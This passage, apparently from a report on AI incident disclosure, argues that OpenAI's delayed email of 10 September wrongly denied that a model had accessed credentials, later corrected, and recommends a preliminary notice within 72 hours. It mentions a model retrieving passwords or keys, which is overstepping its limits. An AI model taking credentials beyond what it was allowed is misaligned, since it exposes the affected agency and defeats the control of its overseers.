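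Speed also makes reports less accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that trusted the first message might not have changed its passwords. OpenAI had taken four weeks to send that message, so waiting had not prevented the error. A short first notice within 72 hours, marked as preliminary and followed by corrections, would let the agency start its own investigation and treat its passwords as stolen until it knew more.
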